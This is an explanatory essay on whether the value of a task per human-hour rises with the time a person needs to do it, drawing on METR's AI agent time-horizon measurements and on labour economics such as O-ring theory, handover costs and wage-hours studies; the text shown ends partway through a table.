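# Does the Economic Value of a Task Rise with the Time a Human Needs to Do It?

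## What it means for a task's value to rise with its length

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little human direction. For example, it might read a bug report, search the code, write a fix and run the tests. People who track agents usually rate them by the length of the tasks they can finish, measured in human completion time, which is the working hours a competent person needs for the task, leaving out waiting periods. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold in a year.

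Anyone who forecasts what AI companies will earn has to convert the length of the tasks their agents can do into money. If next year's agents do tasks ten times longer than this year's, their sellers might earn ten times as much per task, or more, or less. Many forecasters assume ten times as much. This assumption matters a lot because revenue from agents could help pay for frontier scaling, the training and running of ever larger AI models with ever more computing power.

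A task's total value almost certainly rises with its length, if only because people drop long jobs that aren't worth the hours, so the long jobs that remain tend to be worth a lot. The open question is how value per human-hour, which is a task's value divided by its human completion time, changes with length. A 100-hour audit worth $6,000 and a one-hour review worth $60 differ a hundredfold in total value but have the same value per human-hour. Longer tasks can therefore be worth more in total even if each extra hour adds less value than the one before it.

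### One task, three prices

"Value" is ambiguous. Suppose an online shop owner wants a script that matches each day's orders against the bank statement, and a competent programmer would need 20 hours to write it.

The script's replacement cost is what it would cost to have a person do the task, which is $1,200 at a wage of $60 an hour. The market price is what the owner pays for the finished script. A freelancer who has written something similar before might quote $800 and still make a profit. The buyer's benefit is what the script is worth to the owner. If it saves four hours of bookkeeping a week at $30 an hour, the benefit is about $18,700 over three years.

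All three figures describe the same 20 hours of work, but they can change independently. Suppose an AI agent can write such scripts cheaply, and competition between sellers pushes the price down to $50. The replacement cost is still $1,200, since a person would still need 20 hours, and the script still saves the owner the same bookkeeping. The AI seller's captured share, the part of the replacement cost that it receives as revenue, is about 4%. Multiplying hours by wages is therefore not enough to forecast revenue. Benchmarks that set a task's value equal to hours times wage also can't settle whether value is proportional to time, because that formula makes it proportional at a given wage.

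METR has made this kind of replacement-cost calculation for the NanoGPT speedrun, in which contributors compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately had an AI model estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work per one-percent speedup, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR calls the number very uncertain. Most of those hours went into ideas that failed, so the human completion time of an open-ended task has to include time spent on failed ideas. The $2,500 is also a poor measure of the benefit to a buyer. A one-percent speedup would save a hobbyist pennies, but it would save $1 million for a company with a $100 million training bill if it carried over to the company's own models.

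### The length elasticity

A simple formula keeps these questions apart:

V = a × t^β

Suppose a task's value is V = a × t^β, where t is its human completion time in hours and a is the value of a one-hour task. The exponent β is the length elasticity, meaning that a task 1% longer is worth about β% more. The value per human-hour is V/t = a × t^(β−1). If β is 1, every hour is worth a, whatever the task's length. If β is above 1, longer tasks are worth more per hour, and if it is below 1, they are worth less per hour. Total value rises with length for any β above zero.

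With a = $60, the formula gives these values (rounded):

| Human completion time | β = 0.9 | β = 1 | β = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $60 | $60 | $60 |
| 10 hours | $480 | $600 | $760 |
| 100 hours | $3,800 | $6,000 | $9,500 |
| 1,000 hours | $30,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |

A 100-hour task is worth $38, $60 or $95 an hour at β = 0.9, 1 or 1.1. A difference of 0.1 in the exponent changes a task's value by only a fifth to a quarter for each tenfold increase in length, but the effect compounds. At 1,000 hours, the task is worth four times as much at β = 1.1 as at β = 0.9. If the length of task that agents can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow from one hour to 1,000 in about three years.

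The formula describes an average, and two ten-hour tasks can differ in value by far more than anything in the table. It also assumes one exponent at every length, when the relationship could be steep for short tasks and flat for long ones. β can also differ between senses of value. Replacement cost at a fixed wage has β = 1 by definition, while market prices for the same tasks might have β = 0.9 if buyers get a discount on big jobs.

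The comparison also depends on what counts as one task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes its measurements, treats 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could work on them in parallel. In METR's sense, a long task is a coherent unit that nobody can trivially split. Pricing needs the same rule. A thousand separate one-hour tasks bring in $60,000 at any β, whereas a single 1,000-hour task brings in $30,000 at β = 0.9, so a seller whose agents could do either would earn more from the short tasks, given enough buyers. At β = 1.1, the long task brings in about twice as much as the short ones.

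### How METR measures the time horizon

METR rates AI models by human completion time, the horizontal axis here. A model's time horizon is the human completion time of tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method.

The researchers began with 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with an automatic check for success. One of the shortest, rated at three seconds, was to pick the shell script out of four file names. One of the eight-hour tasks was to write custom code for graphics chips that made a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, then worked on most of the tasks, making more than 800 timed attempts that totalled 2,529 hours. A task's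 length is the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that limits the effect of one very slow attempt. For 21 tasks without usable timings, the researchers estimated the length.

Next, each AI agent tried each task about eight times, and every try counted as a success or a failure. For each agent the researchers fitted a curve:

p = σ(k × (log h − log t))

where p is the probability of success on a task of length t, and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The fit supplies h and k. When t equals h the bracket is zero and p is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, k, sets how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. (Kwa and colleagues write it as β, but it has nothing to do with the length elasticity.) Because the curve runs on the logarithm of length, the step from one hour to two counts for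 as much as the step from ten to twenty, which makes the doubling a natural unit of progress. Value follows the same logic: each doubling of length multiplies it by 2^β, or about 1.87 at β = 0.9 and 2.14 at β = 1.1.

The choice of a 50% success rate matters to a buyer. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons were four to six times shorter at 80% success than at 50%, so an agent with a ten-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take a human around two hours.

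Their first estimate was that time horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019, from two seconds for GPT-2 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. Later estimates show faster growth. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, gave a doubling time of about 131 days for models released since 2023. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put Claude Opus 4.6 at around 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and explained that the benchmark was nearly saturated. By May METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment and colleagues added harder tasks for the November update, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on the added tasks with checkable answers. Ten times that would be 270 hours, nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

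The growth rate of the time horizons looks more reliable than their level. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the choice of tasks often makes the horizons uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, and that reasonable alternative curves lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for errors in the human timings. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. The doubling time could also change if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, but there was no data to test this.

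METR's staff record how long a task takes people and whether an agent succeeds, but not what the result would sell for. Kwa and colleagues remark that tasks begin to be economically relevant projects in their own right at around one hour, and that eight-hour tasks are valuable software projects, but this is an impression, and they give no prices. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

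The tasks are also easier to check than most paid work. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its employees found none of the results useful, although they rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026, summarizing reporting by MIT Technology Review). OpenAI has similarly reported that its models do worse on the real tasks its employees assign them than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite.

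A task's length, and so its estimated value, also depends on who is timed. METR times people who are new to the project, much like a newly hired contractor. On a small set of METR's own coding tasks, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A fix that takes a maintainer half an hour could therefore take a contractor two and a half to nine hours. At $60 an hour, its replacement cost would be $30 if a maintainer would otherwise do it, or $150 to $540 if a contractor would.

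Counting the time an outsider needs to learn the system can distort β as well as the price level. If two jobs take an insider 1 hour and 20 hours and are worth $60 and $1,200, β is exactly 1. If an outsider needs two extra hours on each, the measured lengths become 3 and 22 hours. Value then rises 20-fold while length rises about sevenfold, so the estimated β is near 1.5 even though the pay for each job is the same.

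### Length, difficulty, complexity and calendar duration

People discussing "long tasks" often confuse four properties that don't always occur together. For example, proofreading a thousand pages takes a long time but is easy. Finding the key idea in a proof may take only ten minutes, but most people will never manage it.

METR deliberately uses length as a stand-in for difficulty, and calls the time horizon "a measure of the difficulty of a task". Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested how good a stand-in it is. Using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, they estimated each task's difficulty for AI, mainly from which systems solved it and how often, and compared it with human time. The two rise together over most of the range, but difficulty is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one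 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why the same relationship should hold for longer tasks. They also cite earlier work outside software, on video understanding and on a broad range of economically relevant tasks, in which human time predicted AI success poorly.

*BRIDGE* (2026) similarly places tasks on a separate difficulty scale before converting that scale into hours. It predicts how long people need for a task from how well AI models do on it, so even a perfect scale of this kind would measure difficulty for AI rather than the difficulty for people that wages depend on.

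A task is more complex the more its parts depend on one another. METR's example of a typical multi-hour task is debugging a system in which each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed. Searching ten million words for one sentence could take a person longer, but it is less complex because a hundred people could divide up the text and work independently. A task's length doesn't measure this complexity or some other things that matter to an employer. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty or a changing environment, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length.

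Calendar duration is the easiest of the four to separate, but it still causes confusion. The sale of a house may take three months and contain 40 hours of work. A "month-long task" is more ambiguous, because Kwa and colleagues count a month as 167 working hours, while a machine running day and night for a month runs for about 730. The time horizon measures how long a task takes a person, not how long an agent spends on it. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 27-hour task may occupy an agent for only a few hours. The replacement cost is based on the 27 hours, while the agent's running time mainly affects what the seller spends on computing.

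## Why pay per hour could rise, hold steady or fall as tasks get longer

Valuing a 27-hour task at a flat hourly wage assumes β is 1. This is a sensible starting point because workers and buyers can both switch between long and short jobs.

### Switching between long and short jobs

Suppose a programmer can fill a 40-hour week with one-hour jobs at $60 each and earn $2,400. A client who offers $2,000 for a single 40-hour job will find no takers, because anyone able to do it can earn more from short jobs. A programmer who asks $3,000 for it will also fail if the client can split the job into forty one-hour pieces and pay $2,400 in total. The price therefore settles at $2,400, so the value per human-hour is $60 at both lengths and β is 1. Economists call this process arbitrage, in which people exploit a price gap until it closes.

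If workers find long jobs duller than short ones, hourly pay for long jobs can be higher by just enough to make up for it. If workers find long jobs more secure, hourly pay can be lower by just enough to offset that benefit. Economists call this principle equalizing differences. McLaughlin, in *Sherwin Rosen*, lists Rosen's 1986 paper on it among his most cited.

The argument fails if the client can't split the job, as with METR's long tasks. Competition between workers can still hold the price at $2,400, because programmers would leave their short jobs to underbid anyone asking $3,000. But that requires enough people who are able and willing to do the long job, and most of the reasons β could exceed 1 are reasons there might be too few of them.

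### Scarce skill

Long tasks may contain problems that few people can solve. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, modelled firms in which ordinary workers learn to solve the common or easy problems and pass the rare or hard ones to specialists. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2006), in *Organization and inequality in a knowledge economy*, extended the idea to a whole economy and found that these hierarchies widen wage differences. Low-skilled workers learn less and earn relatively less than they would if everyone worked alone.

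This theory is about difficulty, so it predicts a higher β only if longer tasks contain more hard problems. The size of the effect depends on whether the specialist does the whole task or only the hard part. Suppose a one-hour task costs $60, and a 100-hour task includes ten hours of work that only a $200-an-hour specialist can do. If the specialist does all 100 hours, the task costs $20,000 and β is about 1.26. If a $60-an-hour worker does the other 90 hours, it costs $7,400 and β is about 1.05. A firm that can give specialists only the hard problems therefore avoids most of the premium for longer tasks.

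Firms may gain a lot from dividing work this way. *The Returns to Knowledge Hierarchies* (2016), a study of US lawyers, estimated that hierarchies raise productivity by at least 30%. But there is little evidence overall, and in *Knowledge-based hierarchies*, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2015) described the empirical literature as nascent.

Scarce skill can also raise β above 1 across the whole market even when it is exactly 1 for every worker. The specialist earns $200 an hour on short jobs too, so average pay per hour rises with length only because specialists do a larger share of long jobs than of short ones.

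### One mistake that ruins the whole

The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and it exploded because one kind, the O-rings, failed in the cold. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a theory of wages on this kind of fragility. A product takes n steps, each done by one worker. A worker's skill q is the share of the product's value that survives that worker's step on average, so a worker with q = 0.99 might ruin the product one time in a hundred. Leaving out machinery, the wage is:

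w(q) = qⁿ × B

where B is the output per worker if everybody performs perfectly. Small differences in skill matter more as the steps multiply. In a ten-step product, a team of workers with q = 0.99 preserves 90% of the value and a team with q = 0.95 preserves 60%, so the careful workers earn 1.5 times as much. In a 100-step product, the figures are 37% and 0.6%, and the careful workers earn about 60 times as much. Kremer assumes that employers can't make up for this with numbers, because two mediocre chefs don't add up to one good one.

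Firms can also choose how complex a product to make. Kremer assumes that the value of each step, B(n), rises with the number of steps, but by less and less. A firm adds steps until the proportional gain from one more equals the added risk of ruining the product, or B′(n)/B(n) = −log q. More careful workers therefore make more complex products.

A simple choice of B(n) turns this into a value for β. Suppose B(n) = b × n^γ, with γ between 0 and 1. Then:

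1. The best number of steps is n = γ/(−log q).
2. The share of value that survives all the steps is qⁿ = e^(−γ), which is the same for every firm.
3. The wage is e^(−γ) × b × n^γ, so it rises with the number of steps.
4. Every step takes the same amount of labour, so the total hours are proportional to n, and β = 1 + γ.

If γ, the extra value per step that buyers see in complicated products, is 0.1, workers who fail one step in a hundred make products with about 10 steps. Workers who fail one step in a thousand make products with about 100 steps and earn 26% more per hour. This premium depends on γ. If γ were zero, firms would make their products as simple as possible, because each extra step would only add a risk of failure.

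A longer task also doesn't always have more steps in Kremer's sense. Kremer points out that having one worker put on the bolt and another the nut doesn't make a mistake more likely. A waiter could count as one step with q = 0.97 or three steps with q = 0.99, with the same result. A car has more steps than a bicycle because more things can go wrong that affect the whole product. Proofreading a thousand pages takes many hours, but a missed typo on page 300 doesn't spoil the other pages. *O-ring and foolproof sectors* (Collins 2013) describes Garett Jones's version of the theory, which adds "foolproof" sectors alongside the fragile ones. In foolproof work, O-ring theory gives no reason for β to differ from 1.

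The order of the steps also affects pay. Kremer considers production in stages, where workers can spot a failed piece and stop working on it. The most skilled workers then do the last stages, because a late mistake destroys more work. For example, Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt painted the face and hands. In a 100-hour task at $60 an hour, a fatal mistake in the first hour wastes $60 of labour and one in the last hour wastes $6,000. A worker who is one percentage point less likely to make that mistake in the last hour saves $60 on average, so a buyer could double the pay for that hour and break even. In a ten-hour task, the same difference would save only $6.

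### Large sums at stake

Pay can also depend on how much money is at stake in the work. Rosen (1982), in *Authority, Control, and the Distribution of Earnings*, argued that a talented top manager raises the productivity of everyone below, so the best managers run the largest firms and earn far more than their extra ability alone would suggest. This family of theories takes its popular name from Rosen's earlier paper, "The Economics of Superstars" (1981). In the lecture slides *Superstars & Mediocrities*, Autor (2026) dates the theories' empirical success to 2008 and later, and contrasts them with a rival view that chief executives' pay depends on the problem of getting them to act in the owners' interests.

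Rosen's managers earn more because more is at stake in their decisions, not because their tasks take longer, so the theory affects β only if stakes and hours grow together. Suppose reviewing a $1 million contract takes a lawyer ten hours and reviewing a $100 million contract takes 100 hours. A better lawyer who saves the client 0.1% of the contract's value is worth an extra $100 an hour on the small contract and an extra $1,000 an hour on the large one. The client with the large contract will outbid the other for the better lawyer, so β will be above 1. If the 100-hour contract were worth only $10 million, the better lawyer would be worth an extra $100 an hour on both, and neither client would have a reason to pay more than the other.

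Stakes therefore raise β only if they grow faster than hours. Stakes unrelated to task length, as in a ten-minute decision on whether to recall a car, make the value of individual tasks vary more but leave β unchanged.

### Handing work over

A client can split almost any job, but each new worker needs time to read up on it. Suppose that takes half an hour for the 40-hour job. Cutting the job into forty one-hour pieces then takes 60 paid hours, or $3,600, so one person could charge up to $90 an hour for the whole job before splitting became cheaper. At that rate β would be 1.11. But a sensible client would cut the job into four ten-hour pieces, which adds only two hours of reading and brings the total to $2,520, so one person could charge at most $63 an hour.

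Handovers cost much more when each worker has to understand everything that came before, as in debugging a complicated system. If learning the earlier work takes half as long as doing it did, the second, third and fourth workers need 5, 10 and 15 extra hours. The job then takes 70 hours and costs $4,200, so a single worker could charge up to $105 an hour.

These figures are upper limits, because if many programmers could do the whole job, competition would still bring the price down to $60 an hour. Handover costs raise β when few people can or will stay on a job to the end, which may also be why some employers pay more per hour for long working weeks.

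### Working without pay

Someone who takes on a long job for a fixed price risks working for weeks and earning nothing. At $60 an hour, a 40-hour job is worth $2,400. If the client pays only on success and the chance of success is 80%, the worker must charge $3,000 to earn $2,400 on average. Compared with a one-hour job that pays $60 for certain, this gives a β of about 1.06.

In this example, pay per hour rises with length only because longer jobs fail more often. If the one-hour job also had an 80% chance of success, its price would be $75 and β would be 1 again. In general the price is w × t/p, where w is the hourly wage, t the job's length in hours and p the probability of success. For β to stay at 1.06 at every length, p would have to fall from 87% at ten hours to 76% at 100 hours and 66% at 1,000 hours.

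The $3,000 is also the price for a worker who doesn't mind risk. A worker who needs the money for rent might want $3,200, which would raise β to about 1.08. If the client pays a nonrefundable $1,200 deposit, the worker needs only $1,500 more on success, and β falls to about 1.03. Lawyers who work for a share of the winnings face the same risk on a larger scale.

This premium can mislead anyone who studies prices, because a list of finished jobs leaves out the failed ones, which paid nothing. The list shows the 40-hour job at $75 an hour, but the worker earned an average of $60 an hour over every attempt. β is therefore 1.06 for buyers of finished work and 1 for the people doing it.

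### Start-up costs and bulk discounts

Every job has some costs that don't depend on its length, such as reading the brief, agreeing on terms and sending the invoice. If these take half an hour and the worker charges for them at $60 an hour, then:

| Human completion time | Price | Price per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $90 | $90 |
| 10 hours | $630 | $63 |
| 100 hours | $6,030 | $60.30 |

β is about 0.85 for jobs of one to ten hours and about 0.98 for jobs of ten to 100 hours. Start-up costs therefore make short jobs expensive per hour but hardly affect long ones, so a single exponent fits the whole range badly.

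The effect reverses if the human completion time includes the start-up hours and the buyer pays only for the result. β is then above 1, as it is when an outsider's learning time counts towards a task's length. Software maintenance may be an example, since a programmer has to understand an old program before changing it. Banker and Slaughter (1994) presented evidence in *Project Size and Software Maintenance Productivity* that larger maintenance projects are more productive.

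Bulk discounts come from the time workers spend between jobs. A freelancer who can sell only 30 hours of a 40-hour week has to charge $80 an hour on short jobs to average $60 over the week. The same freelancer would accept a 40-hour contract at $60 an hour, which gives a β of about 0.92 between a one-hour job and the contract. The arbitrage argument depends on workers being able to fill the week with short jobs. The discount exists because many can't, and it should shrink when demand is strong.

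### Falling output per hour

Large projects may also produce less per hour. The best-known evidence comes from software, where the engineer Barry Boehm developed the Constructive Cost Model, or COCOMO, to predict how much work a program will take. According to lecture slides by Potok at the University of Tennessee, Boehm based it on 63 projects at TRW, an aerospace and electronics company. The basic formula is:

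effort = c × size^E

where effort is in person-months, size is in thousands of lines of code and c is a constant. The exponent E is 1.05 for small, familiar projects, 1.12 for intermediate ones and 1.20 for ambitious projects under tight constraints. At 1.20, ten times as much code takes almost 16 times as much work, and output per hour falls by 37%.

Size grows as effort to the power 1/E, so if buyers pay in proportion to size, price does too. β is then 0.95 for the small projects, 0.89 for the intermediate ones and 0.83 for the ambitious ones.

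The later version also allows for gains from size. The USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000) describes a model calibrated on 161 projects, in which E depends on five ratings, including how familiar the product is and how well the team works together. E ranges from 0.91 with the best ratings to 1.226 with the worst, which correspond to β values of 1.10 and 0.82. A program of 100,000 lines takes 194 person-months with the best ratings and 832 with the worst. The manual attributes the losses from size mainly to communication between people and the work of fitting together the parts of a large system.

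These losses may not apply to a task that one person does alone, because that person has no colleagues to coordinate with. Course slides from the Rochester Institute of Technology put the small, familiar projects at 2,000 to 50,000 lines. Even 2,000 lines take about five person-months by the original formula, or about 750 hours at the newer manual's 152 hours a month. That is far longer than the 27-hour tasks at the edge of what METR measures in public AI models.

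Researchers also disagree about whether large software projects are less productive, as Comstock, Jiang and Davies note in *Economies and Diseconomies of Scale in Software Development*. Jørgensen and Kitchenham, in *Interpretation problems related to the use of regression models*, cite a survey of twelve studies whose values of E run from 0.66 to 1.49. Eight of the values are below 1, which implies that larger projects are more productive. Most software professionals believe the opposite. Banker and Kemerer (1989), in *Scale Economies in New Software Development*, tried to reconcile the two views by arguing that productivity rises with project size up to some point and then falls. If they are right, and buyers pay by size, β would be above 1 for small projects and below 1 for large ones.

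Few clients pay by the line. If they pay by the hour, the price is proportional to the hours worked, however little each hour produces. When hourly output falls, clients get less for each hour, and they respond by cancelling large projects or splitting them into smaller ones.

### Telling the mechanisms apart

Several of these mechanisms predict similar values of β, so an estimate of β alone won't identify the cause. Other observations can help:

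| Mechanism | Effect on β | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce skill | Above 1 | The premium disappears when the same person's long and short jobs are compared |
| One mistake ruins the whole | Above 1 | Fragile tasks pay more per hour than equally long tasks with independent parts |
| Large stakes | Above 1 if stakes grow faster than hours | Among equally long tasks, pay rises with the money at risk |
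| Handovers | Up to a ceiling above 1 | The premium is larger where newcomers take longer to catch up |
| Payment risk | Above 1 | The premium disappears under hourly pay, or once failed jobs count as zero |
| Start-up costs | Below 1 for short jobs, near 1 for long ones | The hourly price levels off after the first few hours |
| Bulk discounts | Below 1 | The discount shrinks when workers are fully booked |
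| Falling output per hour | Below 1 if buyers pay by size | Hours per unit of output rise with size, especially in teams |

An estimate of β near 1 doesn't prove that arbitrage produced it, because opposing effects can cancel. For a small software project, a payment-risk premium and pricing by size might separately give β = 1.06 and β = 0.95, which combine to about 1.01. If the client guaranteed payment but still paid by size, β would fall to 0.95.

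Errors in recorded hours can also make pay per hour seem to fall as tasks get longer. Suppose β is really 1, but a fifth of the variance in log recorded hours is random error. Some tasks look long only because someone overestimated their hours, so their prices are low for their recorded length, and the reverse is true of tasks that look short by mistake. A regression of log price on log hours then gives a β of about 0.8, even though pay per hour doesn't change with task length.

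Jørgensen and Kitchenham showed that this problem can reverse the conclusions of software studies. They estimated the relationship between effort and size in both directions for ten data sets. Every data set showed either gains from scale or no clear effect when they predicted effort from size, and either losses from scale or no clear effect when they predicted size from effort. If effort and size vary equally and their correlation is 0.8, the first regression gives an exponent of 0.8 and the second implies 1.25 for the same projects.

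Anyone estimating β can run the same check by predicting price from hours and then hours from price. If the two estimates of β fall on opposite sides of 1, the data can't show whether longer tasks pay more or less per hour. A wide range of task lengths helps, because a given error in the hours distorts the estimate less when tasks run from minutes to months than when they all take one to ten hours.

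## Wages by task complexity and by hours worked

Surveys of millions of workers record their pay and hours but not how long each task takes, so economists cannot estimate β directly from wage data. Instead, they have compared pay with the complexity of people's work and with their weekly hours, both of which might go along with long tasks. A wage is what an employer pays for a person's time, so both comparisons bear on a task's replacement cost, and much less on its market price or the buyer's benefit.

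### Complex work pays more

The US Department of Labor maintains O*NET, a database that describes about 900 occupations by the tasks people do in them and the abilities they need. *Complex-Task Biased Technological Change and the Labor Market* (Caines, Hoffmann and Kambourov, 2017) combines 35 O*NET ratings, such as those for originality and complex problem solving, into a single index of complexity. Scientists, medical professionals and senior managers rank near the top, and cleaners and many machine operators near the bottom.

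They then matched the index to the hourly pay of about 2.7 million American men in 1980 and 670,000 in 2005. In 1980, men in the most complex occupations earned about 40% more per hour than men of similar age, education and race in the least complex ones. In 2005, they earned about twice as much. The gap was smaller, about 11% in 1980 and 50% in 2005, when the researchers compared the average pay of some 310 occupations and adjusted for more differences between workers, such as the share who were married.

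Other economists had argued that pay depends mainly on whether a job is routine, meaning that it follows fixed procedures a computer could take over. Caines and colleagues found no significant link between routineness and the level of pay after accounting for complexity. By the usual index, accountants do very routine work but rank in the 79th percentile for complexity, while bus drivers do some of the least routine work and rank in the 13th.

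These results imply a β above 1 if complex occupations consist of longer tasks. O*NET has no data on how long tasks take, so it can't be used to test that assumption, and complex work isn't always long.

Autor and Handel (2013), in *Putting Tasks to the Test*, came closer to measuring task length. They used a survey with a usable sample of 1,333 American workers to study how often people had to solve problems that took at least 30 minutes. About 43% of workers did so every day. The share was 59% among college graduates and 27% among people who had stopped at high school.

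Autor and Handel made a scale of abstract work by combining these answers with three others: the length of the documents people read, how often they used high-school maths or above, and how much of the day they spent managing others. This scale and similar ones for routine and physical work helped predict who earned more, both between occupations and among people in the same occupation. O*NET gives every programmer the same ratings, so it can't be used alone to compare people within an occupation.

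We can still infer little about β from this result, because a half-hour problem and a three-week problem both count as "at least 30 minutes", and the scale mixes the answer with maths and management. The OECD's *Annex A. Indicators of skills use at work in PIAAC* lists the same 30-minute question among those put to workers in its Survey of Adult Skills. The OECD's *Why skills use matters* reports a statistically significant link between hourly pay and the use of each skill examined, even after adjusting for occupation, education and literacy. Agasisti, Johnes and Paccagnella (2020), in *Tasks, Occupations and Wages in OECD Countries*, used the survey to extend Autor and Handel's analysis to 20 countries. Adding countries doesn't help with the length problem, though, since the question has the same 30-minute cutoff everywhere.

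### How people divide their working time

O*NET records how often people do each task. *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work* (Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) uses this to estimate how much of a job each task takes up. It converts the survey answers into times per year, counting a daily task as 260 and an hourly one as 2,080. It then compares 290 occupations using the 2024 pay of 838,747 American workers, controlling for education, age, sex and industry.

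Hourly pay was about 10% lower in occupations where the routine share of the work was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between occupations. Pay was about 6% higher in jobs that were one standard deviation more concentrated on a few tasks. This premium for specialization was about 10% in the least routine occupations and disappeared in the most routine ones.

The penalty for routine work is weak evidence that β is above 1, since Bouquet and Sheffi expect non-routine tasks to take longer. The premium for specialization isn't evidence of this, because the most specialized workers by this measure may mostly repeat short tasks. Someone who does a task every hour can hardly spend more than an hour on it each time.

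Bouquet and Sheffi had no data on task durations, so they assumed that every task in an occupation takes equally long. They tested this assumption by making non-routine tasks longer. The original estimates still explained 86% of the variation in how people divide their time when non-routine tasks took twice as long as routine ones, but only 56% when they took five times as long. Bouquet and Sheffi think durations are unlikely to differ by more than a factor of ten. That limit seems too low for a lot of professional work. A lawyer might spend five minutes on an email and 50 hours preparing for a hearing, which is a 600-fold difference.

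The specialization result also depends on the choice of weights. When the researchers weighted tasks by O*NET's importance ratings, as other economists have done, specialization was associated with about 4% lower pay.

### Long weeks

Comparisons of pay with weekly hours look more like estimates of β, because hours at least measure time. In *A Grand Gender Convergence*, Goldin (2014) estimated how annual earnings rise with weekly hours in each occupation, which gives an exponent like β, but for weekly hours instead of task length.

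The estimates came from about 960,000 American college graduates who worked full-time in 2009 to 2011. Goldin focused on the 95 or so best-paid occupations. The exponent was above 1 in law and in almost half of the business occupations. In science and technology it was above 1 only for actuaries. Pharmacists' earnings were nearly proportional to their hours.

Goldin attributes the difference to how easily one worker can replace another. A pharmacist can take over from a colleague at lunchtime, and the customers will hardly notice. A corporate client wants the lawyer who knows the case, and briefing someone else takes time, so a lawyer who is often away is worth less per hour. In Goldin's model, a worker who puts in a fraction λ of full-time hours produces

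Q = λ × k if λ is above a threshold λ*, and Q = λ × k × (1 − δ) if it isn't,

where k is the output of a full-time worker and δ is the share that the employer loses when the worker isn't there enough.

Suppose a large law firm gets $100 of output an hour from a lawyer who works 40 hours a week, but 30% less per hour from one who works only 20. A small firm gets $80 an hour regardless of hours worked. If pay equals output, a lawyer who wants to work 20 hours will choose the small firm, earning $1,600 a week instead of $1,400. A lawyer who wants to work 40 hours will choose the large firm and earn $4,000. The second lawyer works twice as many hours as the first and earns 2.5 times as much, which is an exponent of 1.32, even though neither firm's hourly rate rises smoothly with hours.

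Goldin checked this explanation against O*NET's descriptions of working conditions. Time pressure is 1.5 standard deviations above the average of the 95 occupations for lawyers, and about half a standard deviation below it for people in science and technology. *Nonlinear Occupations and Female Labor Supply Over Time* reports that the share of people in occupations that pay more per hour for long weeks has grown over four decades, as has the size of the premium.

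A single exponent implies that hourly pay rises or falls at the same rate however long the week. *Hours and Wages* (Bick, Blandin and Rogerson, 2022) avoids this assumption by sorting more than half a million American men, surveyed between 1995 and 2007, into five-hour bands and comparing each band with men who worked about 40 hours. Hourly pay was roughly a fifth lower at 30 hours and peaked at about 50. At 55 hours it was back to its 40-hour level, and at 65 hours it was about 10% lower. Weekly earnings were almost flat beyond 50 hours.

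The same hump appeared across age groups, education levels, occupations and industries. The fall after 50 hours came mainly from salaried workers, and the pay of men on hourly wages barely declined. Overstated hours explain little of this fall. When Bick and colleagues compared the men's answers with time diaries, those who reported 65 to 69 hours had overstated their week by only about five hours.

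### A long week is not a long task

An exponent for weekly hours can't be used as β, because weekly hours don't measure task length. A family doctor may fill a 60-hour week with 200 short appointments, while a part-time novelist may spend 20 hours a week on the same book for two years. The fall in pay beyond 50 hours a week is no reason to expect lower hourly pay for a 200-hour task, which one person can do in five ordinary weeks.

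Weekly hours are still useful evidence on handovers, because difficult handovers can create a premium for long tasks as well as for long weeks. Goldin's results suggest that this premium is more likely in law and business than in science and technology. METR's tasks are technical, so this reason for a high β looks weak for the work on which people measure AI agents most carefully.

The evidence is limited even here, because someone can be hard to replace without doing any long tasks. A trader who answers clients' calls all day has to be at the desk, but each call may take two minutes.

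### Skilled people get the long tasks

Because skilled people do more of the long tasks, those tasks can look better paid even when no worker earns a length premium. Suppose a bookkeeper earns $30 an hour and an auditor earns $75, and each earns the same rate on every task:

| Worker | Human completion time | Value of task | Value per human-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper | 1 hour | $30 | $30 |
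| Bookkeeper | 10 hours | $300 | $30 |
| Auditor | 10 hours | $750 | $75 |
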